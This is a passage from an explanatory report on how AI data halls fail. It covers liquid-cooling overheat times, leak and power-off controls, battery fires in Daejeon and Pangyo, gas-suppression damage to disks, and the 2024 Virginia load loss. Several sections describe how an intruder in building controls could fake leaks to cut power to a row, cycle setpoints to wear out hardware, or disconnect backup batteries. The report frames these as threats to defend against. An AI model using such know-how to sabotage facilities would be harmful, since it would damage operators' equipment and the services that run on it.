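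Operators still sometimes have reason to investigate. Weiss points out that when TRITON first shut down the petrochemical plant in June 2017, the manufacturer examined the safety controllers and found nothing wrong. The plant restarted with the malware still on an engineering workstation, and investigators found it only after a second shutdown in August. Tampering also remains possible in the Sydney failure despite the lightning, because altered software could lie dormant until the next voltage sag.

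Several kinds of evidence could separate the two explanations:

- **A repeat of the fault.** If a chiller with the manufacturer's original software also fails to restart after the same sag in a test, there is no need for an attacker to explain the outage.
- **The software and settings on the failed chillers.** A difference from the manufacturer's clean copy that no technician can account for would be a strong sign of tampering.
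- **Access records.** Logins and network traffic from the weeks before the sag, including the chiller maker's remote connections, could show who was able to make a change.

The physical monitoring that Schumacher recommends would show that a pump never ran, but not why it received no signal. Microsoft asked the chillers' manufacturer to find out why, and later fixed the automatic restart in software. These steps are consistent with an ordinary defect, and publishing the manufacturer's findings would let outsiders check whether that was the cause.

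## How quickly a liquid-cooled AI hall overheats and what protects the chips

In the Sydney outage, almost three hours passed before staff started shutting down the remaining equipment. Chips in a liquid-cooled AI rack would have to slow down or switch off much sooner, within seconds if the coolant stops flowing. They may have minutes if only the chillers stop and the pumps keep running.

### The heat in one rack

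The GB300 NVL72, a current rack from the chip maker NVIDIA, holds 72 accelerators. According to the server maker Lenovo, it draws 135 kilowatts, with peaks of up to 155, and releases about 118 kilowatts of heat into the liquid and 18 into the air. The liquid cools the processors and the chips that link them, while fans cool the storage drives, some network parts and the power distribution board. The air-cooled parts give off as much heat as two ordinary racks.

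The previous model, the GB200 NVL72, consumes about 120 kilowatts, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware*. QCT (2025), another server maker, specifies a coolant flow of up to 130 liters per minute for it, or about 2.2 kilograms per second. The coolant may enter at up to 45 °C and leave at up to 65 °C. Warming one kilogram of coolant by 1 °C takes about 4 kilojoules, so at full flow, 120 kilowatts warm the coolant by about 14 °C.

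### The heating calculation

When heat removal stops, the heat stays in the rack. In a short time dt, a power P releases P × dt of heat. Warming a mass m with specific heat c by dT takes m × c × dT. Setting the two equal gives the heating rate:

dT/dt = P / (m × c)

If 120 kilowatts of heat go into 60 kilograms of coolant with a specific heat of 4 kJ/(kg·K), the coolant warms by 120 / (60 × 4) = 0.5 K per second. A 20 K margin then lasts 40 seconds.

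The 60 kilograms and the 20 K are assumptions, but QCT's limits allow a better estimate of the margin. In ASHRAE Journal's *Liquid Cooling in Data Centers, Part 3*, a podcast recorded in February 2026, members of ASHRAE's data center committee say they tried to make 30 °C the common supply temperature. Coolant that enters at 30 °C leaves at about 44 °C, which leaves 21 K, or about 42 seconds, before it reaches the 65 °C limit. Coolant that enters at 45 °C leaves at about 59 °C and reaches the limit in about 12 seconds. Warmer coolant saves chiller energy but removes most of this margin. Crossing the limit puts the rack outside its specification but doesn't break anything by itself.

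The formula also leaves out the metal in the rack, which absorbs heat and slows the warming. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026) counts the servers, cold plates and pipes along with the coolant, and subtracts the heat that escapes to the room. Lenovo's trays weigh 675 kilograms in total (18 compute trays of 29 kilograms each and 9 switch trays of 17 kilograms each). *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) uses a specific heat of 0.5 kJ/(kg·K) for such hardware.

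A larger problem is that the formula assumes the heat spreads evenly, which is realistic only while the coolant circulates. Once the pumps stop, most of the coolant sits in pipes away from the chips and absorbs little heat. The table therefore includes a hypothetical 1-kilowatt chip whose heat goes only into the copper plate on top of it.

| What absorbs the heat | Heat | Heating rate | Time to warm by 20 K |
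|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 rack: 60 kg of coolant | 118 kW | 0.49 K/s | 41 s |
| GB300 rack: the same coolant and all the trays | 118 kW | 0.20 K/s | 98 s |
| One chip: 0.5 kg of copper | 1 kW | 5.2 K/s | 4 s |

Denser racks will shorten these times. The podcast's speakers describe racks of 400 to 500 kilowatts as the next step. A 500-kilowatt rack would need about 250 kilograms of coolant to match the 40 seconds in the original illustration.

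### When the coolant stops flowing

ASHRAE's estimate of the time available after coolant stops flowing still comes from a 2017 experiment at Binghamton University. In *Failure Analysis of Direct Liquid Cooling System in Data Centers*, Alkharabsheh, Ramakrishnan and Sammakia switched off both pumps on a rack of 14 servers. At full load, the hottest processors began to slow automatically after 23 seconds with coolant at 45 °C and after 34 seconds with coolant at 20 °C. At a quarter of full load, the times were 56 and 82 seconds.

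With the warmer coolant, these processors normally ran at about 61 °C. They warmed by 26 K in 23 seconds, or about 1.1 K per second, before slowing down at 87 °C. Their temperature then stopped rising.

These were ordinary processors rated at no more than 160 watts, and air carried away about a quarter of their heat. A current accelerator draws several times as much power, and air removes a smaller share of its heat. NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin, has no fans, according to NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*. The Binghamton times are therefore probably too long for an AI hall.

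ASHRAE's *Data Center Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Resiliency*, a late 2025 request for research proposals, contrasts the roughly 30 seconds measured at Binghamton with time constants of 5 to 10 minutes for air-cooled servers. Dustin Demetriou, who leads thermal engineering for IBM's systems, says in the podcast that operators of liquid-cooled servers have about five seconds to save their data. Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection* claims that a high-power chip can reach its limit in under a second.

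Five seconds is close to the result for the copper plate. A 1-kilowatt chip would warm by 20 K in one second only if all its heat stayed within about 130 grams of copper. Vertiv's figure would therefore require a smaller temperature margin, a more powerful chip or very poor contact with the cold plate. Vertiv also sells backup power. A fully loaded accelerator would probably take between a few seconds and half a minute to overheat.

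Losing one of two pumps is much less serious. In Binghamton it cut the flow to 68% of normal, and the chip temperature rose from 61.1 to 61.8 °C. The researchers expected no slowdown even with the rack full. However, both pumps were already running, and Demetriou warns that a second pump starting from rest would take a few seconds, which is too long. Running both pumps all the time avoids this delay if one fails mechanically, but an intruder who controls the CDU may be able to stop both.

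### When only the chillers stop

If the pumps keep running, the chips stay in good thermal contact with the coolant. Ko and colleagues estimate chip temperature as the coolant supply temperature plus an amount that depends on the chip's heat and the thermal resistance between chip and coolant. At constant load and flow, the chip therefore warms by one degree for each degree the supply warms.

The supply warms slowly because the heat spreads through all the water in the system. A hypothetical 2-megawatt hall with 20,000 kilograms of water would warm by 2,000 / (20,000 × 4) = 0.025 K per second, or 1.5 K per minute. A margin of 20 K would last about 13 minutes.

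That may be long enough for the chillers to restart. Engineered Systems' *The Heat Is On but the CRACs Are Off* gives a power failure timeline for an air-cooled hall, in which water at the right temperature returns after about eight and a half minutes. With half as much water, the hypothetical hall would use up its margin in less than seven minutes.

Operators can gain time by storing cold water in a tank. The tank needs to hold about 24 cubic meters to absorb 2 megawatts for eight and a half minutes while warming by only 10 K. The pumps also need UPS power to keep running through a grid failure. ASHRAE wrote in its request that UPS backup for pumps and chillers was not typical. By the time of the podcast, its committee members described both stored cold water and pumps on UPS power as necessary.

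Wild (2026), in *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling*, compares these measures in a simulation by the engineering consultancy Cundall. With neither, temperatures passed ASHRAE's limits within seconds of a total grid failure. Putting the pumps and air-cooling fans on UPS power delayed the rise somewhat. Stored cold water helped most, keeping the water reaching every CDU within limits throughout the failure. Cundall sells this kind of modeling, but it also compared the results with a live test in October 2025. Water temperatures at the storage tanks matched to within 0.2 °C, but the comparison does not cover temperatures at the chips.

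Backup power for the pumps and stored water protect against power failures better than against intruders. A pump on UPS power still stops when its controller receives a stop command, and stored water cools the chips only if it is pumped to them. In a liquid-cooled AI hall, the CDU and pump controls therefore need protection first, because losing them leaves staff no time to respond.

The arrangement of the CDUs determines how many racks one failure affects. Supermicro's *In-Rack Coolant Distribution Unit (CDU)* describes a unit that serves a single rack through its own loop, so a broken pump cannot affect the next rack. This isolation helps less against an attacker if the CDUs share a flaw or a password.

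### Which protections need the BMS

If coolant flow is lost, the CDU should respond first. It measures flow, pressure and temperature and can speed up a remaining pump. If that fails, the chips have their own protection. According to NVIDIA's *Runbook*, each GPU tracks how far it is from its temperature limit, and the hardware slows it down past a set threshold. In *Nvidia-smi GPU T.Limit/ GPU Shutdown T.Limit Temp*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, one user's readout shows the slowdown at 2 °C above the maximum operating temperature and a full shutdown at 7 °C above. The thresholds on other models may differ.

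Slowing down reduces the heat an accelerator produces, and in Binghamton that was enough to stabilize the temperature. If the accelerator still produces too much heat, it has only those last 5 °C before it turns off.

Operators can also move the computing load elsewhere. ASHRAE's 2024 guidance recommends planning to complete the move before the servers start to slow down, according to Data Center Dynamics' *ASHRAE publishes liquid cooling guidelines as chip power moves into uncharted territory*. The paper on orbital data centers argues that this is too slow to be the main protection for chips, and that hardware must cut the power within a few seconds at most. The paper is right about training jobs spread over thousands of accelerators. Pausing such a job is quicker than moving it and could protect the hardware nearly as well, since idle processors in Binghamton stayed within safe temperatures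 without any coolant flow.

Leaks need a different response because the danger is liquid on live electronics. NVIDIA divides the work between the trays' own controllers, its Mission Control software and the customer's BMS:

| Event | Response | Role of the BMS |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of flow | CDU adjusts its pumps | Usually none |
| Chip too hot | Chip slows down, then turns off | None |
| Leak in a compute tray | The tray's controller starts a shutdown timer | None |
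| Leak in a switch tray | Mission Control turns the tray off | None |
| Rack leak detected by Mission Control | Mission Control cuts the output of the rack's power shelves | Opens the rack's breakers and closes its coolant valves |
| Rack leak detected by the BMS | The BMS opens the breakers and closes the valves | Controls the whole response |
| Leak affecting a row | The BMS cuts power to every rack in the row and stops the row's CDU | Controls the whole response |

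An intruder in the BMS therefore can't turn off the chips' own temperature protection. But the BMS can cut power to a whole row, because a real leak may require it. Someone who faked a leak could stop hundreds of accelerators at once, and the shutdown would look like a normal safety response.

Staff can check such an alarm against the sensors in the trays. NVIDIA's *Leak Detection* shows that the management software records which tray reported a leak and whether the sensor was at a cold plate or in the tray's piping. These sensors would not detect a leak under the floor, so a BMS alarm that they don't confirm is a reason to inspect the row, not proof of an attack.

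NVIDIA recommends a firewall and encryption for the server that passes messages between the BMS and Mission Control. Securing this connection is especially important because it links facility equipment to software that can turn computers off.

### Whether an attack could destroy accelerators

An attacker who remotely manipulated only the cooling would mostly force accelerators to shut down. The Binghamton processors survived repeated losses of coolant flow, but the researchers restarted the pumps once the chips reached a set temperature, to avoid damage. Their experiment supports the claim that throttling works, but it did not test what would happen if the pumps stayed off.

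Some engineers warn of hardware damage. ASHRAE's 2024 bulletin says that a loss of cooling "can be catastrophic" at extreme chip powers, and lists reduced performance and hardware damage from rapid temperature spikes as the two main concerns. In the podcast, David Quirk, who runs the engineering firm DLB Associates, says that if the flow ever stops, "we're going to fry a bunch of servers" and the data center will stay down. Demetriou describes the same event as the servers "going down". Neither cites a case. Quirk's prediction would come true only if the chips failed to shut down in time or other parts overheated after they did.

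Damage to other parts is the more plausible of these. Vertiv points out that memory, power regulators and storage may be less well protected than the chip. Quirk adds that a 4,000-pound (about 1,800-kilogram) cabinet holds a lot of heat, which has to go somewhere after the coolant stops flowing. In Sydney, heat ruined components in storage machines. An attack could therefore leave most accelerators intact but disable many servers until technicians replaced smaller parts.

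ASHRAE wrote in its request that there was no published data on how quickly coolant can safely warm after various failures. It has since awarded the research project, which is to cover chips of up to 1,000 watts, include laboratory tests and collect failure records from working sites. According to Quirk, the project will define failure as a chip reaching 85 °C or starting to throttle. It will therefore show when chips have to slow down, but its laboratory tests may not show what destroys them. Repair records that separate failed accelerators from failed memory, regulators and storage would be more direct evidence of that.

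### Slower kinds of damage

An undetected intruder could try to wear out equipment. The published cooling guidelines cover accidents and poor maintenance, but many of their safeguards would also limit deliberate harm.

Opening a valve too quickly in a shared loop can cause a pressure surge that exceeds the pipes' rating, according to *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers*. ASHRAE's May 2026 bulletin recommends modeling such surges in advance and setting relief valves below the maximum pressure the servers can take, StorageReview reports in *ASHRAE TC 9.9 Flags Four Ways Direct-to-Chip Cooling Loops Go Wrong*. A spring-loaded relief valve works regardless of software commands. *Smart IoT-Based Leak Forecasting and Detection for Energy-Efficient Liquid Cooling* (2025), a small proof of concept, found that coolant pressure and humidity reveal a leak quickly.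 Air temperature in the rack barely changes at first, so an operator who watches only temperatures could miss the leak.

**Condensation.** Moisture in the air condenses on pipes colder than the dew point and can drip onto electronics. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) advises designers to keep the cooling water above that temperature. In a humid hall, an intruder could cause condensation by lowering the coolant setpoint. A minimum temperature built into the CDU would prevent this if the BMS couldn't change the limit, and a separate humidity sensor would give a warning.

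**Coolant chemistry.** Most systems of this type use water with about 25% propylene glycol. The wrong mixture flows differently and carries less heat, trapped air damages pumps, and corrosion releases particles that clog the cold plates, whose channels can be as narrow as 50 micrometers. These problems mostly come from careless installation and are hard to cause over a network. Air can also stay dissolved until the loop gets hot under heavy load, so problems may appear weeks after startup without an attack. ASHRAE recommends laboratory tests of the coolant when a loop is first filled, after large top-ups and at regular intervals. These tests also catch problems that a falsified sensor reading would hide.

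Parts expand and contract as their temperature changes, and Quirk says that fast changes stress circuit boards and their connections until servers fail. Lenovo allows the air entering a GB300 compute tray to change by no more than 20 °C per hour. Quirk said in February 2026 that the industry had no such guidance for liquid. An intruder could exploit this gap by repeatedly moving a setpoint up and down within its normal range, which might not trigger any alarm. Controllers that limit how quickly a setpoint can change would help, as would an alarm on the rate of change. More water in the loop also smooths the swings.

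All four kinds of damage take longer to cause than a forced shutdown, so the intruder has to stay longer and staff have more chances to notice. The damage could still be expensive, since Quirk's colleague Justin Seter estimates that the equipment connected in a single row is worth about $100 million.

### What an abrupt stop costs a training job

A long training job regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model and training state, so it can resume after a failure. An abrupt stop loses the work done since the last checkpoint. If failures come at random times, the average loss is half the interval between checkpoints, plus the time to restart.

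For example, a hall with 15 GB300 racks has 1,080 accelerators. If the job saves every 30 minutes, a sudden stop wastes 15 minutes of work on average, or 270 accelerator-hours. If the job also runs in nine other halls of the same size and can't continue without the first, the loss is 2,700 accelerator-hours.

Five seconds' warning is unlikely to be enough to save a large model, so operators can't count on a last-minute checkpoint. Saving more often reduces the loss but takes time from training. In most cases, more computing time would be lost while the hall stays down. If staff need ten hours to inspect the racks, restore the cooling and make sure the intruder is gone, the same ten-hall job loses another 108,000 accelerator-hours unless it can continue in the other nine halls.

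## Battery fires, fire suppression and emergency power-off

A burning lithium battery can't shut itself down as an overheated accelerator does. Battery fires have kept data centers down for longer than the cooling failures in Tokyo and Sydney. Fire-safety equipment has also caused outages. Fire-suppression gas has ruined hard disks, and an emergency power-off button, installed to protect firefighters, has cut power to healthy servers.

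### The Daejeon fire

The National Information Resources Service runs data centers for the South Korean government. On the evening of September 26, 2025, workers at its Daejeon center were moving lithium-ion batteries out of a fifth-floor server room when one sparked and caught fire, according to *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a paper from South Korea's national AI strategy committee. The room burned out, and all 709 government systems at the center stopped. The fire destroyed most of the 384 batteries on the floor and left one person with minor burns, according to The Asia Business Daily's *National Fire Agency Activates 'Central Emergency Rescue Control Headquarters'*.

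The work was a safety measure. When the center opened in 2005, it had a separate battery room in the basement, but after adopting cloud computing in 2012 it put batteries in the server rooms. Managers decided to move them back to the basement because of a 2022 fire at a private data center in Pangyo.

South Korea's state auditor reported in September 2026 that the main contractors had illegally subcontracted the job to two firms that were not registered for electrical work. Those firms cut the power to only one of the eight battery racks and did not insulate the cables properly (Herald Business, *감사원 “국정자원 화재는 총체적 인재…”*, 2026). The auditors presume that sparks between racks 4 and 5 started the fire, and they note that the firms worked without the manufacturer's help (Financial News, *BAI*, 2026). Batteries are dangerous to dismantle because charged cells keep a voltage across their terminals,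 and any rack still connected can feed current into a fault in the next one.

The batteries' age was the first suspected cause of the fire. The cells dated from 2012 and 2013 and had passed their recommended 10-year life, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Another Lithium Battery Accident... Industry on High Alert*. Age may have made the fire worse, but a new battery can also spark if someone disconnects it while it is live.

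| Korean time | Event |
|---|---|
| September 26, about 20:15 | A battery catches fire |
| 23:02 | Power to the burning room goes off |
| 23:13 | Firefighters begin to use water |
| September 27, 02:50 to 06:20 | Staff shut down all the center's systems |
| 18:00 | The fire is out |
| September 28, 05:30 | Cooling returns on the second to fourth floors |
| 20:00 | Staff begin to restore systems |
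| November 14 | 693 systems are working again in Daejeon |
| December 30 | The last 16 are working at another center, in Daegu |

The Asia Business Daily's *Financial Services Restored* reported that the gas suppression system went off but had no effect. The center's manual told staff to cut power to the room and cover the equipment with waterproof sheets. They did neither before the firefighters arrived, and they asked the firefighters not to spray water because it might damage the network. The request caused a delay of about three hours and did not save the equipment in the room.

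Rooms that did not burn were also out of service. Lower-floor rooms had to wait for cooling, and staff were still cleaning dust off storage equipment on the fifth floor in mid-October.

The worst damage was the permanent loss of civil servants' work files on G-Drive, which held 858 terabytes and had no backup, according to The Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire*. About 191,000 people at 74 agencies lost files (The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*). Another 237 systems had backups, but in the same server room as the originals. Only 54 of the 709 systems had a disaster recovery system, and staff used seven of them.

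Full recovery took 95 days. The auditors blame part of the delay on poor planning, because the center started with the most heavily damaged rooms instead of the most urgent systems. Twelve of the 58 highest-priority systems took more than three weeks to restore. The auditors put the total damage at 351.1 billion won, almost six times the center's own estimate of 59.7 billion won ($44.4 million), but their figure has a different scope because it includes lost working time and the cost to the public.

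The center had also refused a fire safety inspection because its server rooms were a security zone. The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) dates the refusal to five months before the fire, while Herald Business dates it to May 2024. The security restriction, meant for intruders, also excluded fire inspectors, who were the people most likely to notice that batteries and servers shared a room.

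### Pangyo, Singapore and the question of sabotage

When fire broke out at the Pangyo data center on October 15, 2022, the batteries were in their own basement room, but some of the UPS equipment was not fully separated from them. Heat from the fire made those UPS units fail, and part of the building lost power. Oh reports in *Cause of the Pangyo Data Center Fire Ultimately Attributed to the Battery* that staff then cut all the power so that firefighters could safely use water. The fire was out in about eight and a half hours, but it caused a long outage at Kakao, whose messaging app most South Koreans use.

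A fire at Digital Realty's SIN11 data center in Singapore on September 10, 2024 also began among lithium-ion batteries. It took about a day and a half to put out and disrupted Alibaba's cloud service, among others. The fires in Singapore, Pangyo and Daejeon each took far more computing equipment offline than they burned.

No data center battery fire is publicly known to have resulted from an intrusion. Live racks and badly insulated cables are enough to explain the Daejeon fire. The cause of the Pangyo fire is less certain, because investigators traced it to a battery but never found out what ignited it. The battery management system showed nothing abnormal until just before the fire, which is consistent with a sudden short circuit inside a cell. It is also consistent with an intruder having altered the system to report false values, but no published evidence suggests this happened. Park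 Cheol-wan, a professor who studies batteries, complained that the government had released no data with its findings and called for the forensic report to be released. The system's firmware and logs, if they survived, would be the evidence to look for in that report.

### How a cell runs away

Thermal runaway begins when a lithium-ion cell produces heat faster than it can lose it. Once the cell is hot enough, chemical reactions inside it release heat and speed up as the temperature rises. Heat loss to the surroundings also rises, but more slowly, so the cell keeps getting hotter until it vents gas or burns.

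A hypothetical cell in a room at 25 °C loses 0.05 watts of heat for every degree it is warmer than the room. Its reactions produce 1 watt of heat at 80 °C, doubling with every further 10 °C.

| Cell temperature | Heat produced | Heat lost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 °C | 1 W | 2.75 W | Cools |
| 90 °C | 2 W | 3.25 W | Cools |
| 100 °C | 4 W | 3.75 W | Warms |
| 110 °C | 8 W | 4.25 W | Warms faster |

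This cell recovers by itself from 90 °C but not from 100 °C. Real cells have different thresholds, but the pattern explains why disconnecting a battery works only early on. Disconnecting it stops the current, but past the threshold the reactions inside the cell keep heating it. A fire spreads when a burning cell heats its neighbors past their thresholds. Suppression gas does little because the cells release oxygen as they burn and the gas carries away little heat. Water works better because it cools the cells.

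Overcharging, outside heat, a short circuit, physical damage or a manufacturing defect can all start the process. An intruder on the network could try to bring about the first two. Several layers of protection stand in the way, and they differ in how much they depend on software:

| Layer | What it does | Could an intruder undo it remotely? |
|---|---|---|
| Cell chemistry | Iron phosphate cells release less heat and oxygen than the nickel-cobalt-manganese cells in Daejeon | No |
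| Battery management system | Measures voltage, current and temperature and stops charging outside safe limits | Possibly, by changing its firmware or limits |
| Independent disconnect | A fuse, breaker or temperature switch cuts the battery off | Not if it works without the battery management system |
| Spacing and fire walls | Keep one burning cabinet from igniting the next, or the servers | No |

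Iron phosphate cells can still burn and give off flammable gas, so the other layers are still needed. Disconnecting a battery by opening its circuit breaker also can't stop a fault on the battery's side of the breaker. South Korean investigators looked into five fires at energy storage sites, which use large batteries much like those in data centers, and blamed the batteries for four. In the fifth, they presumed that foreign material had touched an exposed conductor between the battery and its circuit breaker, according to The Asia Business Daily's *ESS Fire Secondary Investigation Team*.

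Many sites do not space their batteries apart or wall them off. In June 2025, 69.5% of the facilities running South Korea's most important public systems had no separate battery room, according to the AI strategy committee. Rules in force since February 2026 require batteries to be spaced apart and separated by fire walls from computers and UPS units. They also ban power cables from running through battery rooms and require owners to track the age of their cells. On December 3, 2026, the government approved mandatory safety procedures for installing, replacing and moving major data center equipment, according to Telecompaper's *Korea tightens data centre safety requirements following battery fire*. The Daejeon center is to close in 2030, according to ZDNet Korea's *윤호중 행안장관, 국정자원 대전본원 점검* (2026).

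### Attacks on battery management systems

Researchers have taken over real battery management systems, but mostly in small consumer products. In 2011 the security researcher Charlie Miller found that the controllers in Apple laptop batteries still had the chip maker's default passwords. He could rewrite the firmware and change what the battery reported to the laptop. He ruined several batteries in the process, but none caught fire.

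*E-Trojans* (2024) put modified firmware on the battery controllers of Xiaomi electric scooters and demonstrated ransomware that lets the cells drain below their safe voltage until the owner pays. The test used real cells, and the product's normal protections were in place until the firmware disabled them. The attack reduced battery capacity but caused no fire.

Armis' forged firmware made a small UPS smoke in the laboratory by attacking its power electronics, not its battery cells. None of the three tests used the kind of battery cabinet that supports a data hall, which has its own fuses and breakers. The tests are good evidence that an attacker could falsify a battery's readings or wear it out, but weak evidence that an attacker could set a hall on fire.

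To start a fire by overcharging, an attacker would probably have to control the charger, stop the battery management system from reacting, and hope that no independent device opened the circuit. The charger is usually part of the UPS, while the battery management system may come from the battery maker, so the attacker might have to break into two products. The attack would be easier where one controller handles both charging and battery management and also operates the only disconnect.

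Switching the batteries off should be much easier. A battery management system must be able to disconnect its cells to protect them. An intruder who triggered this disconnection would break nothing, and the servers would keep running on grid power. At the next grid failure, however, the hall would lose power for the seconds before the generators started. Staff can catch this if the UPS raises its own alarm when the battery voltage disappears, or if they regularly test the batteries under load.

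Besides their shared firmware, the batteries that some AI halls put in every rack have the drawback of sitting beside the servers, an arrangement South Korea is now trying to end.

An operator can test how far a battery fire would spread without knowing how an attacker might start it. In the UL 9540A fire test, a laboratory forces a cell into thermal runaway and records whether the fire spreads to neighboring cells, modules and cabinets. If it doesn't spread to another cabinet, an intruder who ignited one cell would probably destroy one cabinet at most.

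### When fire suppression does the damage

Many data halls use gas to put out fires because it leaves no water or residue on the electronics. The system stores the gas under high pressure and releases it through ceiling nozzles within a minute or two, which can be extremely loud.

On September 10, 2016, ING Bank tested the gas fire suppression system at its data center in Bucharest. The gas came out at a higher pressure than expected, and the noise damaged dozens of hard disks. Customers in Romania could not use their cards, cash machines or online banking for about 10 hours.

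In April 2018 a gas fire-suppression system went off at a DigiPlex data center near Stockholm that Nasdaq used for its Nordic exchanges. The noise apparently damaged disks, and the markets opened several hours late.

A hard disk is sensitive to noise because it reads data with a head that floats just above a spinning platter. The data tracks are far narrower than a human hair, so a small vibration can push the head off its track. Reading and writing then fail until the noise stops, and the head can also damage the platter. *Blue Note* (Bolton, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2018) used sound from ordinary speakers to stop hard disks from working and crash the computers that depended on them.

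Solid-state drives have no moving parts, so the noise of a fire-suppression discharge is unlikely to harm them. AI servers generally use them for data they need quickly. But the same site may keep training data or old checkpoints on hard disks, which are cheaper for large volumes, and losing those disks could stop a training job even if every accelerator survived. Using quieter nozzles and placing them away from the disks both help.

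A gas discharge can also shut down servers in a hall without hard disks, because many fire suppression systems first turn off the air handlers to keep the gas in the room. In September 2017, technicians accidentally released the gas during maintenance at one of Microsoft's data centers in northern Europe. The air handlers shut down as designed, the temperature rose, and some servers turned off or restarted. In a liquid-cooled hall, losing the air handlers would affect only the air-cooled parts, unless the fire system also stops the pumps.

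Gas suppression systems normally have their own control panel, which releases the gas only when two detectors sense smoke or someone operates a manual release. The panel usually sends alarms to the BMS but takes no commands from it. In that case, an intruder in the BMS could hide an alarm from staff who rely on its screens, but could not release the gas. A panel that appears separate on the drawings may still be reachable, as the TRITON attackers reached a plant's separate safety controllers. Operators can check whether the panel connects to the BMS through a simple relay contact, which can only report a state, or through a network link that also accepts instructions.

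### The button that turns everything off

An emergency power-off button cuts power to a whole computer room at once. Firefighters need a way to do this because a room with a UPS stays live after the grid supply goes off, and spraying water on live equipment can kill. For this reason, the US National Electrical Code requires a shutoff for the computers and their air conditioning in rooms that use its special wiring rules for computer equipment, which are more permissive about cables under raised floors.

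The emergency power-off button has to cut every source of power to the servers. It typically sends current to a trip coil in each breaker or signals the UPS to turn off its output. Cutting only the grid supply would leave the servers running on batteries, and cutting only the "A" side of a 2N design would leave them running on the "B" side. A single circuit therefore has to reach both sides, so one fault or attack on that circuit can shut down both, which the rest of the design is meant to prevent.

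In January 2005, a customer at a Seattle data center pressed the emergency power-off button by mistake, cutting power to the blogging site LiveJournal, which was hosted there. LiveJournal was offline for about a day, long after the power returned, because its staff had to check and repair databases that had lost power while writing data. An attacker could have done little more harm with the same button, and pressing it takes no skill.

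An attacker's chances of doing this remotely depend on what the button is connected to:

- **A button wired directly to the trip coils** has no software. An intruder has to be in the building, or persuade someone who is.
- **A button whose state the BMS only displays** is almost as safe, provided the connection carries information one way.
- **A fire alarm panel that also triggers the shutoff** adds a second way in. A fault or a false alarm in the panel can then stop the hall.
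- **A shutoff that passes through a PLC or the BMS** can be triggered by anyone who takes over that controller.

A data center may have a remote power-off even if nobody calls it an emergency power-off. NVIDIA's leak response, for example, lets the BMS cut power to a whole row of racks, and staff can switch off many UPS units through their network cards. A hall may therefore have both a hard-wired red button that is inspected every year and a remote command that does the same thing and needs only a password.

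Data center owners may want to remove the emergency power-off button, and the US electrical code sometimes allows it. Since 2011, sites with critical systems have been allowed to omit the button if they have an approved procedure for cutting the power, qualified staff always available to guide firefighters, and suitable fire detection and suppression. Owners can also wire the room under the code's ordinary rules, which don't require the button.

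The Daejeon data center fire shows the risk of relying on a procedure to cut power. The center had one, but nearly three hours passed before anyone cut power to the burning room. Water was applied 11 minutes later. Removing an emergency power-off button makes sense only at a site whose staff would cut the power faster than that, and unannounced drills are the best way to test whether they would.

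Most operators can lower the risk without removing the emergency power-off button. A hinged cover and a clear label prevent most mistakes, particularly near a door, where people may confuse the button with the door release. Dividing the site into zones lets firefighters cut power to one room without shutting down the others. At Pangyo, staff turned everything off, and a way to isolate the area around the fire might have kept some of the servers running. A key switch that disables the trip circuit during maintenance prevents technicians from tripping it by accident, but it requires someone to stand by to cut the power by hand and an alarm that sounds until the circuit is back in service.

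The safest change is to disable any remote commands that staff don't need and limit the rest to one power side at a time. A command sent with a stolen login would then leave the other side running, and firefighters could still cut power to both sides from the door.

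## The 2024 Virginia load loss and attacks on the grid through data centers

When a data center switches to its own batteries and generators, its servers keep running but the grid loses a large load. On July 10, 2024, data centers in Northern Virginia switched almost simultaneously, and the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of load. A failed part on a power line triggered the event, which was not an attack. Researchers have since studied whether someone could deliberately disturb a grid by renting computers and varying their workload.

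### Six voltage dips in 82 seconds

A lightning arrester, which protects a line from surges, failed and caused a permanent short circuit on a 230-kilovolt line at about 7 p.m., according to NERC's *Incident Review*, published in January 2025. Automatic switches disconnected the line and then tried to reconnect it, which is standard practice because many faults are brief. Because this fault was permanent, each attempt pulled the local voltage down again, to between 25% and 40% of normal.

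| Dip | Seconds after the first | Duration | Dips in the past minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 ms | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 ms | 2 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 ms | 3 |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 ms | 4 |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 ms | 2 |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 ms | 2 |

The data centers' own protection disconnected them from the grid, not the utility's equipment. An ordinary battery UPS takes over during a voltage dip and returns the load to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers, so the grid loses the load only briefly. But some sites use a rotary UPS, in which a flywheel carries the load until a diesel engine starts, and staff usually have to switch the load back by hand.

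Many sites also had a control that switches them to backup power after a certain number of voltage dips in a set time, typically three in one minute, and keeps them there until someone reconnects them manually. In its slides, NERC (2025) calls this "3 strikes you're out". About 1,260 of the 1,500 megawatts of lost load disconnected from the grid at the third dip and stayed off for hours.

This rule is reasonable for a single building, since repeated dips suggest that more trouble is coming, but many buildings had the same rule and detected the same dips. POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a commentary by the Amazon Web Services engineer Shalin Savalia, blames companies for copying reference designs from campus to campus without coordinating them with the utilities' reconnection attempts. Requiring three dips within 15 seconds, a small change to the settings, would have kept the sites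 connected because the dips never came that close together.

### What losing load does to a grid

If load disappears, the generators' turbines supply more power than the grid takes, so the generators speed up and the frequency rises. The initial rate is

df/dt = f₀ × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the lost load and S is the capacity of the connected generators. H is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in their spinning parts could supply that capacity. Suppose H is 4 seconds and a 60 Hz grid loses 1,500 megawatts. With 500,000 megawatts of generators, the frequency rises by about 0.02 Hz per second. With 20,000 megawatts, it rises by about 0.56 Hz per second, which leaves far less time to reduce generation.

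Northern Virginia belongs to the Eastern Interconnection, a grid so large that the frequency peaked at only 60.047 Hz and settled in about four minutes. Voltage rose to 7% above normal because less power was flowing through the lines, and operators switched off capacitor banks to lower it. NERC concluded that neither change was dangerous, but warned that planners have traditionally prepared for losing large generators, not this much load at once.

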